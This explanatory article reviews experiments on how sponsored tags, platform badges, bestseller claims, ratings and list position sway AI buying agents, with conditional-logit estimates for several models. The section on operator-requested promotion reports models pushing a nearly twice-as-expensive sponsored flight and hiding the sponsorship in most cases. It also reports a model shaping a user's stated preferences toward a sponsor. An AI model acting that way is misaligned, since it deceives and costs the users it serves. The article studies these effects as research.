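# How sponsored tags, bestseller badges and star ratings sway AI buying agents

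## What a buying agent sees and how experiments isolate one cue

A buying agent is an AI model that selects a product for a user and, in some services, also pays for it. The user gives a short instruction, such as "find me a good office lamp", and the agent opens a shop, searches, compares the results and puts one item in the cart. Several large companies run such services. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) cites examples including ChatGPT's shopping research feature and Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which can buy an item automatically once its price falls to a target.

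Many of the pages these agents visit were designed by retailers for people. A listing shows a title, a picture and a price, along with cues, which are marks or statements that may sway the shopper. A sponsored tag marks a listing whose seller paid for its placement. A platform endorsement is a badge that the marketplace awards, such as "Overall Pick". A bestseller claim is a statement by the platform or the seller that many people buy the product. The rating display gives the average star score and the number of reviews. Some listings also carry a scarcity notice ("Only 3 remaining"), and a listing's position on the page can matter on its own.

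Earlier research found that rankings and badges shift what people click and buy. Experiments on agents measure selection probability, the share of trials in which the agent picks a given product. If a cue matters, adding it while keeping everything else the same changes that probability.

### How the page reaches the model

Some agents take a screenshot and pass it to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model must find the prices and badges in the picture, and it can miss some. Other agents read the page's HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page, often after software has removed parts of it. These agents receive "best seller" as ordinary text, with its on-screen size and colour mostly lost.

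A shop can also send the agent structured data instead of a page, through what engineers call a headless interface. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, gives a sample record for a gaming mouse pad: price 13.97 dollars, rating 4.7, 38,896 reviews, sponsored "true", overall pick "false", scarcity tag "false". The sponsored tag has its own field, just as the price does. A listing without the tag is explicitly marked "false", so the agent reads about the tag on every product.

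### Why sales figures cannot isolate a badge

The effect of a badge is hard to measure from a real shop's sales records because good products earn badges. If a lamp with an "Overall Pick" badge outsells a similar lamp without one by three to one, part of the gap, maybe most of it, would exist without the badge. The badge may also bring more sales, which bring more reviews, which help the lamp keep the badge.

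The effect of a sponsored tag is hard to isolate in sales data because the payment that puts the tag on a listing often moves the listing up the page too. If the tag repels buyers and the higher position attracts them, a harmful tag could look helpful. An analyst can adjust for price and star rating, but not for factors missing from the data, such as the quality of the photograph or what a language model learned about the brand in training.

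Random assignment solves this problem. If a random number generator decides which lamp gets the badge, then over several hundred trials the badge appears about equally often on good and poor lamps, and in the top and bottom rows. Any difference in how often the agent picks badged and unbadged listings is then due to the badge or to chance.

Real marketplaces have good reasons not to assign endorsements at random, so researchers build mock marketplaces, simulated shops whose listings they control. Agents are also convenient subjects because they start each trial with no memory of the last. An experimenter can show the same model the same eight lamps five hundred times, with new prices each time, whereas a human participant would soon notice the repetition.

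### The ACES mock marketplace

Allouah and colleagues built a shop for this purpose called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). They released the study in August 2025 and revised it that October and December. The team comes from Columbia, Yale and MyCustomAI, which Columbia Business School describes as a firm specialising in bespoke AI models.

In each trial, the agent opens the shop and searches for a product category, and software captures a screenshot of the results, which shows eight listings in two rows of four. The model receives the screenshot with a generic prompt asking for a good product of that kind for someone who has stated no requirements. The prompt tells it to "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person". The model explains its reasoning and then names the one product it would put in the cart. The prompt is deliberately vague because a request for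 the cheapest lamp, for example, would have one right answer and leave little room for a badge to affect the choice.

The eight categories are fitness watches, iPhone 16 Pro covers, mouse pads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines, with eight real Amazon listings in each. The team generated 500 random scenarios per category, so each model faced about 4,000 choices. Each scenario randomly resets the following features of the page.

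| Feature | How ACES varies it | Effect on a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Shuffles the eight listings at random | Every place on the grid is equally likely |
| Sponsored tag | Goes to between one and four listings | A listing carries it in roughly three trials out of ten |
| Overall Pick badge | Goes to one listing without a sponsored tag | A listing carries it in one trial out of eight, on average |
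| "Only X remaining" | Goes to a listing with neither of the other tags | X lies between 1 and 5 |
| Price | Multiplies the original by a log-normal factor (σ = 0.3) | A 20-dollar lamp costs between about 15 and 27 dollars in two trials out of three |
| Rating | Moves up or down by up to 80% of its distance from 5 stars | A 4.5-star product shows between 4.1 and 4.9 stars |
| Number of reviews | Multiplies the original by a log-normal factor (σ = 1) | 1,000 reviews become between about 370 and 2,700 in two trials out of three |

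The changes are large enough to affect a choice but small enough that a stapler listing, for example, still looks plausible. However, no listing carries more than one of the tags, so ACES provides no evidence on whether an Overall Pick badge makes up for a sponsored tag on the same product.

The main experiments test Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off or unavailable, on the grounds that shoppers will not wait for a slow model. A later poster from the same project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, adds Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview.

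The team used the same shop for several side experiments. In one, the team changed only the products' positions, over 1,000 trials per category, to measure each product's market share under a given model. In another, the eight listings were identical except that one cost 1%, 5% or 10% less, or had a rating 0.1 stars higher. This second test has a correct answer, so it can reveal errors of perception. For example, a model sometimes treated all eight listings as the same when one was 1% cheaper.

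A headless version replaces the screenshot with a ranked list of records like the one for the mouse pad. The team has shown two versions of its prompt, one of which asks the model to consider "any special tags or offers". That instruction alone could make the model give a badge more weight, so the headless figures warrant somewhat more caution than the screenshot figures.

### From choices to weights

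With seven features changing at once, a simple comparison of averages would be noisy. Allouah and colleagues instead fit a conditional logit, a standard statistical model in economics that turns observed choices among several options into a weight for each attribute. Each product j in trial i gets a score V:

$$V_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}} \cdot x_{ij} + \sum_{\text{tag}} \beta_{\text{tag}} \, 1\{\text{tag}_{ij}\} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_{\text{rating}} \, \text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_{\text{reviews}} \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j$$

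The probability that the agent picks product j is then its share of the exponentiated scores:

$$P(j \text{ chosen in trial } i) = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

The terms mean the following.

- x records where the listing sits: top row or not, and first, second or third column or not. The bottom row and the fourth column serve as the baseline. The weights on x give the position effect, the change in selection probability that comes only from where a listing appears.
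- 1{tag} equals 1 if the listing carries the tag and 0 if it does not. There is one such term each for the sponsored tag, the Overall Pick badge and the scarcity notice.
- Price and number of reviews enter as logarithms, so equal percentage changes count equally. Going from 10 to 11 dollars has the same effect as going from 100 to 110.
- The rating enters as it stands, and its weight is the effect of one full star. For a rise of 0.1 stars one takes a tenth of it.
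- θ is a constant for each product. It absorbs everything that stays the same across trials: brand, title, picture, and any liking the model has for that item in particular.

The full model adds a random term ε to each score to account for the part of the choice that the listed attributes do not explain. The second formula follows from assuming that ε has a Gumbel distribution.

A weight means little until one converts it into a probability. Suppose that an agent picks a certain lamp in 10% of trials, which leaves 90% for the other seven. A badge with weight β adds β to the lamp's score and so multiplies its exponentiated score by e^β. The other seven scores do not move. The new probability is

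$$\frac{0.1 \, e^{\beta}}{0.9 + 0.1 \, e^{\beta}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4's weight for the Overall Pick badge is 1.060. Since e^1.060 is about 2.886, the badge raises a 10% probability of being chosen to 0.2886 / 1.1886, or 24.3%. The weight's standard error is 0.077, so the 95% interval for the new probability is roughly 22% to 27%.

The same weight always multiplies the odds that the agent picks a product by 2.886, but the gain in percentage points depends on how often the agent picked the product before. A product picked 1% of the time rises to 2.8%, and one picked half the time rises to 74.3%. A claim that a badge "adds 14 points" is therefore incomplete without the baseline.

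The weights also give a cue's price-equivalent, the price premium at which an agent is equally likely to choose a product with the cue or a matched product without it. The two products' scores are equal when the price of the one with the cue has risen by a factor of e^(−β/β_price). For the badge above, with a price weight of −1.623, the factor is about 1.92, a premium of 92%. That increase is more than two standard deviations out in the range ACES tested, so the estimate depends on the form of the formula as well as on the data.

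The conditional logit has two limitations. The team fits one set of weights per model across all eight categories, so each weight is an average over products as different as toothpaste and washing machines. The formula also assumes that when a badge increases one lamp's share, the other seven lose share in proportion to what they had, regardless of how similar they are to it. Human shoppers who switch to a badged product often switch from its closest substitute, and agents may as well.

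A product that an agent never picks has no finite θ, so it has to drop out of the estimate. The counts suggest that this happened often. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the headless version, the regression has 24,500 rows, exactly 49 of the 64 listings times 500 scenarios. That would leave 15 listings that the model never picked, although each must have carried the Overall Pick badge in about sixty of its trials. The weights therefore describe a cue's effect on products that already had some chance of being picked.

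### ABxLab

ACES builds its shop from scratch, whereas ABxLab modifies the pages of an existing website. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe ABxLab in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It is a "man-in-the-middle" system that sits between the website and the agent. It fetches each page, edits the code and passes the edited version to the agent, so the experimenter can change a price or insert a sentence without building a new shop.

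The agent starts with two product pages open in separate browser tabs and an instruction to add the best product to the cart. It reads pruned HTML for the part of the page that would be visible on screen, without images. It can scroll, click and switch tabs, and it writes its thoughts and a short memory before every action. The trial ends when the agent adds a product to the cart or after ten actions.

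The products are 50 pairs of real listings from OneStopMarket, a shopping site that other researchers made for testing web agents. Both products in a pair belong to the same category, their ratings differ by at most ten points out of 100, and the more expensive one costs at most 50% more. Cherep and colleagues removed multi-packs, as well as listings with terms such as "top-rated" in their titles, because those terms would have added another cue.

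The software then inserts one of ten sentences under the title of one product. Examples include "This product is a best seller!" and sentences that mention an expert recommendation, a limited edition, free shipping or a two-for-one offer. Two of the ten are discouraging, such as a warning that the buyer cannot return the item. The analysis counts a discouraging sentence on one product as an encouraging one on its rival. Each combination of sentence and product pair runs three times: without the sentence, with it on the first product, and with it on the second. This gives 1,500 configurations per model. The team ran these on the original pairs, on new pairs with equal ratings, and on the equal-rating pairs again after the software had also made the prices equal. They tested seventeen models, including several reasoning models, in over 80,000 trials.

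ABxLab fully randomises only the inserted sentence. The ratings are real, as are the prices, except where the software equalised them. A higher-rated pair of headphones may also be better in other ways that show on its page, so ABxLab's evidence on ratings is weaker than that from ACES, which randomised ratings too. Equalising the prices provided a good check on the effect of price. The preference for the originally cheaper product largely disappeared, so the agents had been responding to the price itself and not to something associated with it.

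ABxLab reports its effects in percentage points, from a linear probability model, which adds effects up directly instead of passing them through exponentials. A logit version gave closely similar results (a correlation of about 0.93). The linear model compares the two products within each trial, so an effect of +20 means a split of about 60 to 40 between the product with the cue and its rival, and effects can exceed 50 points. Much of the apparent gap between ABxLab's results and those from ACES comes from the difference in units. On ABxLab's scale, the ACES weight of 1.060, which raises a product's chance of being chosen among eight from 10% to 24.3%, would appear as about +49.

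Cherep and colleagues also recruited 30 people through Prolific, a platform for online studies, to make 50 choices each among the original pairs. They responded much less strongly than most models did, but the estimate is rough because the 1,500 decisions were spread over ten sentences. The participants also used a purpose-built choice screen, while the agents worked through browser tabs. ACES has no human comparison.

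### What the two designs leave out

In ACES the agent sees everything it can use on one screen and never opens a product page. Allouah and colleagues note that, as a result, the agent cannot read reviews, scroll, or go back and forth between products, there is no personalisation, and the agent states what it intends to buy instead of clicking. It is hard to guess which way this biases the results. An agent that could read thirty reviews of a lamp might give less weight to its badge, but it might also use badges to decide which lamps to look at more closely, which would make them matter more.

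Agents in ABxLab open product pages and can return to one before deciding, but most decided quickly and did not scroll for more information. The experiment never varied the text of the reviews. None of the ten sentences is a sponsored tag, so ABxLab adds nothing to ACES on paid placement. Its bestseller claim is a sentence with no source given, whereas a shopper on a real site can usually tell the marketplace's badge from the seller's own claim.

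Neither study gives the agent a customer's purchase history. The closest either comes is a short statement of preference, such as a tight budget. Someone who has bought the same toothpaste for ten years, or who returned their last lamp because it flickered, would presumably want an agent to know that, and the information might weaken the influence of many cues. Neither study follows a customer who comes back after a bad purchase. The agent's picks in these trials also don't measure what the user gains from them, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out about ACES and related work.

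Both experiments begin after someone has chosen the eight, or two, products the agent will compare. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) notes a related restriction, that ACES treats the agent as the final decision maker. The paper instead models an arrangement in which the AI ranks the catalogue and shows the customer a handful of products. The agent's weights then determine which lamps the customer sees, and the customer chooses among them according to their own tastes, including any weakness for badges.

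## Sponsored tags and paid position

In research on buying agents, "sponsored" can refer to a label, a slot or an instruction. The label is the sponsored tag itself, the slot is the better place on the page that a seller pays for, and the instruction is an order from the agent's operator to promote a partner's products. A seller on a marketplace normally buys the slot and has to accept the label with it, whereas an instruction requires a deal with the operator. Agents respond differently to each, and results that seem to conflict are often about different ones.

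### The label on its own

In ACES, which randomises the sponsored tag separately from position, the tag alone modestly reduces a product's chance of being picked. In the October 2025 version of the study, adding the tag to a product that an agent picks 10% of the time lowers that rate to 8.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The weights behind these figures are −0.135, −0.248 and −0.263, each with a standard error of about 0.07. The penalty is clear for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4 it is about two standard errors from zero, and the true figure could be anywhere from 7.8% to just under 10%. The ACES team repeated the experiment in late September 2025, and the tag again made all three models less likely to select a product, though newer models may respond differently.

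To offset the sales lost to the sponsored label, a seller would have to cut the price by 8.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 14.3% for GPT-4.1 and 11.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a $20 lamp, that is about $1.60 to $2.90.

The ACES researchers interpret the penalty as a loss of trust in a product because someone paid to promote it. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only what the agents chose, not why. A model might have learned a general bias against advertising from human writing, or it might infer that a product that needs advertising sells badly without it. That inference would be wrong in ACES, where the tags were assigned at random, but the agent could not tell that they were. None of these explanations settles whether the penalty helps the buyer in a real shop.

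### What a slot is worth

In ACES, position has a much larger effect than the sponsored tag. The shares in the table, calculated from the published weights, show how often each model would pick each slot if all eight listings were identical. Without a position effect, every share would be 12.5%.

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
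| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

All three models choose most often from the top row, which gets 77% of Claude Sonnet 4's choices, 74% of GPT-4.1's and 59% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Their column preferences differ. The top-left corner, which a marketplace might expect to sell at the highest price, gets three times an equal share of GPT-4.1's choices but slightly less than an equal share of Claude Sonnet 4's. Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses the third slot in the bottom row more often than the first two in the top row. A shop therefore needs to know which model is being used before it can sell advertisers the best slot.

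Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offsets a price increase of 113% with Claude Sonnet 4, 91% with GPT-4.1 and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Position has a smaller effect in other experiments. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) measures how a hotel's place in a list affects how often language models recommend it. On average, the models recommend the second hotel 2.1 percentage points less often than the first, and the fifth 3.7 points less often. Order makes little difference for most of the models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favours the first hotel by about 26 points. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents chose between two products and took the first one in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, where 50% would mean no bias. The share rose to about 65% when the other cues on the listings were weak.

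That last result suggests that models use order partly to break ties. Tie-breaking can't fully explain the position effects in ACES, where listings differ plainly in price, rating and number of reviews. Screenshots may contribute, since *A Cue's Hidden Price* also reports that the preference for one position became almost deterministic when the models worked from images. But Claude Sonnet 4 strongly prefers the top in the text-only version of ACES too, where the odds of choosing a product are about 7.5 times higher in first place than in eighth. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the format.

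### Inspection and choice

A shopper on a real site first decides which listings to open and then which product to buy, and position can affect either step. ACES uses a single screen, so it measures only the second. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) separates the two steps. Wadi and Ma ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. They compared the sessions with field data on human shoppers.

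The agents searched more extensively than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down the ranking, but the drop was smaller. Unlike the human shoppers, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Wadi and Ma connect this with the "lost-in-the-middle" effect, the tendency of language models to use information in the middle of a long input less than information at either end. With such an agent, a seller in the middle of the list might gain from moving either up or down.

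Position affected the agents' choices mainly at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that showed one. The three ACES models showed large position effects, but they ran with reasoning off or unavailable, the setting in which Wadi and Ma would expect position to matter most. A top slot may have much less effect on a slower, more careful agent.

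Some evidence from outside shopping also suggests that position sways humans more than most language models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines how recommendations spread through groups. In one condition, each participant chose independently from a randomly ordered list, and position bias was low for most of the language models and stronger among the humans. Advertisers should probably not assume that a top slot is worth as much with agents as it is with human customers.

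### Whether the advertisement pays

An advertised product gets both the slot and the tag, so adding their ACES weights estimates the advertisement's net effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to a product's score and the tag subtracts 0.135, for a net gain of 1.089. This multiplies the odds of selection by e^1.089, or about 2.97, which raises a 10% chance of selection to 24.8%.

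The table does the same for all three models. The label-only figures are published, and the rest are calculated from the table of weights. Each figure starts from a product the agent picks 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, same slot | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Bottom row to top row, no label | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
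| Bottom row to top row, with label | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| Bottom-right corner to top-left corner, with label | 19.7% | 43.1% | 8.5% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the gain from the slot is far larger than the loss from the label. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two nearly cancel. The net weight for a move to the top row is only 0.081, about one standard error from zero, so the advertisement might have no effect. A seller who bought the top-left corner would probably lose sales from Gemini agents, because both the first column and the label make that model less likely to choose a product. These figures can go out of date quickly. By the late September run, Gemini's bias toward the top row had grown enough to raise the 10.8% to about 14.7%.

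The calculation assumes that the label carries the same penalty everywhere on the page, although the penalty might be larger or smaller in the top row. It also holds the other seven scores fixed. In practice, one listing has to move down to make room, which would make the gain slightly larger.

Suppose a lamp earns its seller 5 dollars of profit per sale and 1,000 agents search for one. Without the advertisement, the seller makes 100 sales. With it, the seller makes about 248 if the agents run on Claude Sonnet 4, 198 on GPT-4.1 and 108 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The advertisement is then worth up to 74 cents per search with Claude, 49 cents with GPT-4.1 and 4 cents with Gemini. A seller that can't tell which model an agent runs on would have to base its bid on some average of the three values.

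The value of an advertisement also depends on where the product would appear without it. If a lamp is already in the top row, advertising doesn't improve its position, and the seller pays the fee and loses sales because of the sponsored tag. A lamp that would otherwise be on the third page of results, where the agent may never see it, is more likely to sell if it is advertised, even though the tag counts against it. ACES can't measure this benefit, which may be the main reason to advertise to agents.

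With a headless interface, paying for first place can instead make an agent less likely to pick a product. In that version of ACES, GPT-4.1's weight for the sponsored tag is −1.815, while first place in the list is worth only 1.078 more than last place. By the same arithmetic, a product that GPT-4.1 picks 10% of the time in last place would fall to about 5% if its seller paid for first place and the product carried the sponsored tag. With Claude Sonnet 4, the same purchase would raise the rate from 10% to about 30%.

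This evidence suggests that advertising to agents can be worthwhile because it secures a better position, but the sponsored label makes agents less likely to choose the product. The label's effect is small on a web page but, for at least one model, severe in a data feed. If more reasoning reduces the benefit of position, as Wadi and Ma found, and leaves the label penalty unchanged, advertising would become less worthwhile. ACES has no figures for that case.

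### Banner advertisements

Unlike sponsored listings, banners sit outside the results and usually carry their own sales message. Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, built a German-language hotel booking site with a banner at the top and some sponsored hotels among the ordinary ones. They gave four agents ten tasks, such as booking a romantic or luxury holiday, and ran each task ten times. Three agents used the open-source tool Browser Use with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The fourth was Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent.

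All four agents clicked advertisements, but they clicked the banner far more often than the sponsored hotels in the grid. In 100 runs per agent, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each clicked the banner 59 times, Operator 47 times and Gemini 2.0 Flash 29 times. Operator clicked sponsored hotels 20 times, GPT-4o 12 times, Gemini 3 times and Claude never.

The agents may have chosen the hotel in the banner because it suited the request, rather than because it was advertised. The banner offered a discounted Valentine's stay in a historic Paris villa, and most of the tasks asked for something romantic. The experiment had no condition without a banner, so it can't show how often the agents would have booked the same hotel anyway. When a task asked for a cheap holiday or the cheapest one, the three Browser Use agents chose a guesthouse for 139 euros a night in 90% to 100% of runs, whatever the banner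 offered.

The agents booked a sponsored hotel more often when its advertisement repeated the user's words. For two tasks that mentioned Valentine's Day, Stöckl and Nitu added the holiday's name to the image of a sponsored hotel. Across 20 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's bookings of that hotel rose from none to eight, and Operator's rose from none to twelve. There were too few runs to measure the size of the effect reliably, but its direction fits the rest of the experiment, in which the agents used advertisements whose content matched the user's request.

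The last condition replaced the text banner with a picture that had a button laid over it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's banner clicks fell from 59 to 27, but it also picked the advertised hotel 24 times from the ordinary grid and cited the banner's content to justify those choices. GPT-4o mostly moved to a different, sponsored hotel. Gemini 2.0 Flash clicked the banner more often than before. Claude's behaviour is a problem for anyone who sells advertising by the click, because the banner seems to have influenced many bookings without being clicked.

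### When the operator asks for the promotion

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Princeton and the University of Washington, used a different setup in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, testing 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. Eighteen of the 23 recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. This appears to contradict ACES, where a sponsored tag makes a product less attractive.

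The difference is how the agent learns of the sponsorship. In the flight experiment, it learns from its system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before any customer arrives. In the prompt, the booking company asks the assistant to prioritise certain airlines, whose tickets earn the company an extra commission. Wu and colleagues worded this as a suggestion so that a model could decline it. They also picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, which rules out a preference for particular brands as the explanation. Two rewordings of the prompt made no significant difference.

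The tag in ACES shows the agent that a seller has paid the shop, while the prompt in the flight experiment contains instructions from the agent's own operator. Developers train models to follow system prompts within limits, and text on a web page has no such authority. A human assistant might behave the same way, ignoring advertisements when shopping for a friend and promoting the house brand when the manager asks.

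The flight study also tested two of the ACES models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both are less likely to choose a product on a shop page if it has a sponsored tag, but they still promoted their operator's sponsors in the flight study. In one experiment, the traveller asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Claude Sonnet 4 brought up the sponsored alternative anyway in at least 94% of trials in every condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 63% to 84%.

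Wu and colleagues also asked what drives the recommendation, by varying the commission rate r (1%, 10% or 20%) and the traveller's wealth w (from 400 to 200,000 dollars). They modelled the probability of recommending the sponsored flight as

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_{\text{cheap}} - c_{\text{sponsored}}}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_{\text{sponsored}}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the price of each flight. The intercept α captures the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor. The weight β measures how far it responds to what the extra cost means for this traveller, and γ measures its response to the company's commission.

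Almost every model had a moderate to high basic tendency to recommend the sponsor. Most also responded to the traveller's finances, but they responded inconsistently to the commission. The request itself seems to account for most of the effect, and the size of the commission adds little, although a model that already recommends the sponsor nearly every time has little room to respond to a higher one. Even when the traveller could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

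The two arrangements also differ in what the buyer can see. A sponsored tag is visible to anyone who views the page, but in the flight experiment, when models brought up a sponsored alternative, they left out the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average.

An operator's request can be easy to override. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, adding a short request from the user for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero in the OpenAI ones. Telling a model whose interests come first is less dependable. When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, most recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more in nearly every case, often above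 90% of the time. Asking for a table may work better because it shows the price difference before the model recommends anything.

Promotion can also enter before the agent compares any products. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, one model asks the user about their preferences, and a second model, which is never told who the sponsor is, recommends a product. Telling the first model that the platform benefits from a certain product, but that it should stay helpful, changed none of the 40 choices. When the first model was told to ask about the sponsor's strongest feature and leave out the rival's, the second model chose the sponsored product 70% of the time, up from 40%. The products and users were artificial, and the 40 cases came from only 20 distinct situations, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real shops. But the second model received no label,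 paid slot or instruction to promote anything, so an audit of that model alone would have missed the influence.

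## Platform endorsements and bestseller claims

Praise on a listing can come from the marketplace, the seller or an outside expert. A marketplace can base a badge such as "Overall Pick" on sales and return data that shoppers don't see. A seller can write "our best-selling model", often without anyone checking it. An expert who tests products has less to gain from a sale, but the agent often sees the expert's verdict only in the seller's text. The agent would have to leave the page to confirm that the expert gave that verdict.

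A careful buyer would weigh a marketplace's badge and a seller's claim differently. The experiments only partly show whether agents do. ACES randomises the marketplace's badge and ABxLab randomises sentences, but neither compares a badge with a seller's claim on the same listings.

### The "Overall Pick" badge

In ACES, the badge raises a product's chance of selection by all three models far more than the sponsored tag lowers it. Allouah and colleagues found that the badge raises a 10% chance of selection to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 95% interval is roughly 17% to 23% for GPT-4.1 and 39% to 46% for Gemini, so chance can't explain the gap between them.

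The same weights give the price rise that cancels the badge's appeal, e^(β_badge/|β_price|) − 1. For GPT-4.1, this is e^(0.802/1.612) − 1, or about 65%. The table gives the results for the badge and the scarcity notice for all three models. The shares with the notice come from its published weights.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the badge | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
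| Weight of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| A 10% product, with the badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise the badge offsets | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Weight of the scarcity notice | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
| A 10% product, with the notice | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Price cut needed to offset the notice | 4.6% | 6.3% | 14.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most price-sensitive of the three models, yet the badge offsets the largest price increase for it. The badge is worth about eight times as much as a move to the top row for Gemini, but somewhat less than that move for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The 138% figure needs even more caution than Claude's 92%, because ACES would set a product's price that far above the original only about once in 500 draws.

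The badge might attract an agent just by making one listing stand out, regardless of the badge's wording. The scarcity notice is a useful check because ACES also puts it on a single listing per page. The notice's effect is indistinguishable from zero for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and clearly negative for Gemini.

The contrast between the badge and the scarcity notice is sharper in the headless version of ACES, which removes any differences in size and colour. The badge raises a product's selection rate from 10% to 58.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 55.6% with GPT-4.1 and 72.7% with Gemini, while the scarcity notice lowers selection for all three. The badge's content therefore matters, beyond the attention it draws.

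Allouah and colleagues conclude that agents treat the platform's endorsement as a credible signal. A simpler explanation also fits the data. Text about shopping often puts phrases like "best overall" and "our pick" next to recommended products, so a model trained on that text might favour the phrase regardless of who awarded it. Separating the two explanations would require a trial in which the seller, not the shop, calls the product the overall pick.

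### Bestseller and expert sentences in ABxLab

Two of ABxLab's ten inserted sentences are about popularity. One reads "This product is a best seller!" and the other says that more than 50,000 customers have bought it. Two others cite experts. One says that leading experts in the relevant field highly recommend the product, and the other calls it the top pick of Wirecutter, the New York Times's product-testing site.

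Averaged over the seventeen models, the Wirecutter sentence had the largest effect in every version of the experiment, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and then the bestseller sentence. That order is strange from a buyer's point of view, because a free second item halves the price per unit, while the Wirecutter sentence adds only an opinion. When ratings and prices were equal, the two-for-one offer shifted choices by an average of 49 percentage points for durable goods and 58 for consumables. The Wirecutter sentence must therefore have shifted them by about 50 points or more, a split of about 75 to 25 or wider between two otherwise comparable products.

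The recognisable name may explain why this sentence did better than the one about unnamed experts. But the experiment used only one named source, and "top pick" might have had the same effect with another name or no name.

Cherep and colleagues also report each model's average response to all ten sentences. The table shows these averages in percentage points for the three sets of product pairs.

| Chooser | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
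|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23.9 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18.7 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| o4 Mini | 8.5 | 20.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 25.8 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8.8 | 18.7 | 25.2 |
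| GPT-4o Mini | −4.0 | 1.9 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3.7 | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 | −8.0 | −5.7 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

For many models, a seller's claim matters most when the products are otherwise similar. Equalising prices on the same pairs raised o3's response to the claim from 18.7 to 48.4 points and GPT-5's from 21.7 to 53.3. But a claim moved Claude Sonnet 4 by 37 points even when the products had different ratings and prices.

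A figure near zero can reflect a preference for whichever product comes first rather than resistance to marketing. GPT-4.1 Nano favored the first product it viewed by about 90 points, so strongly that no sentence could change the outcome.

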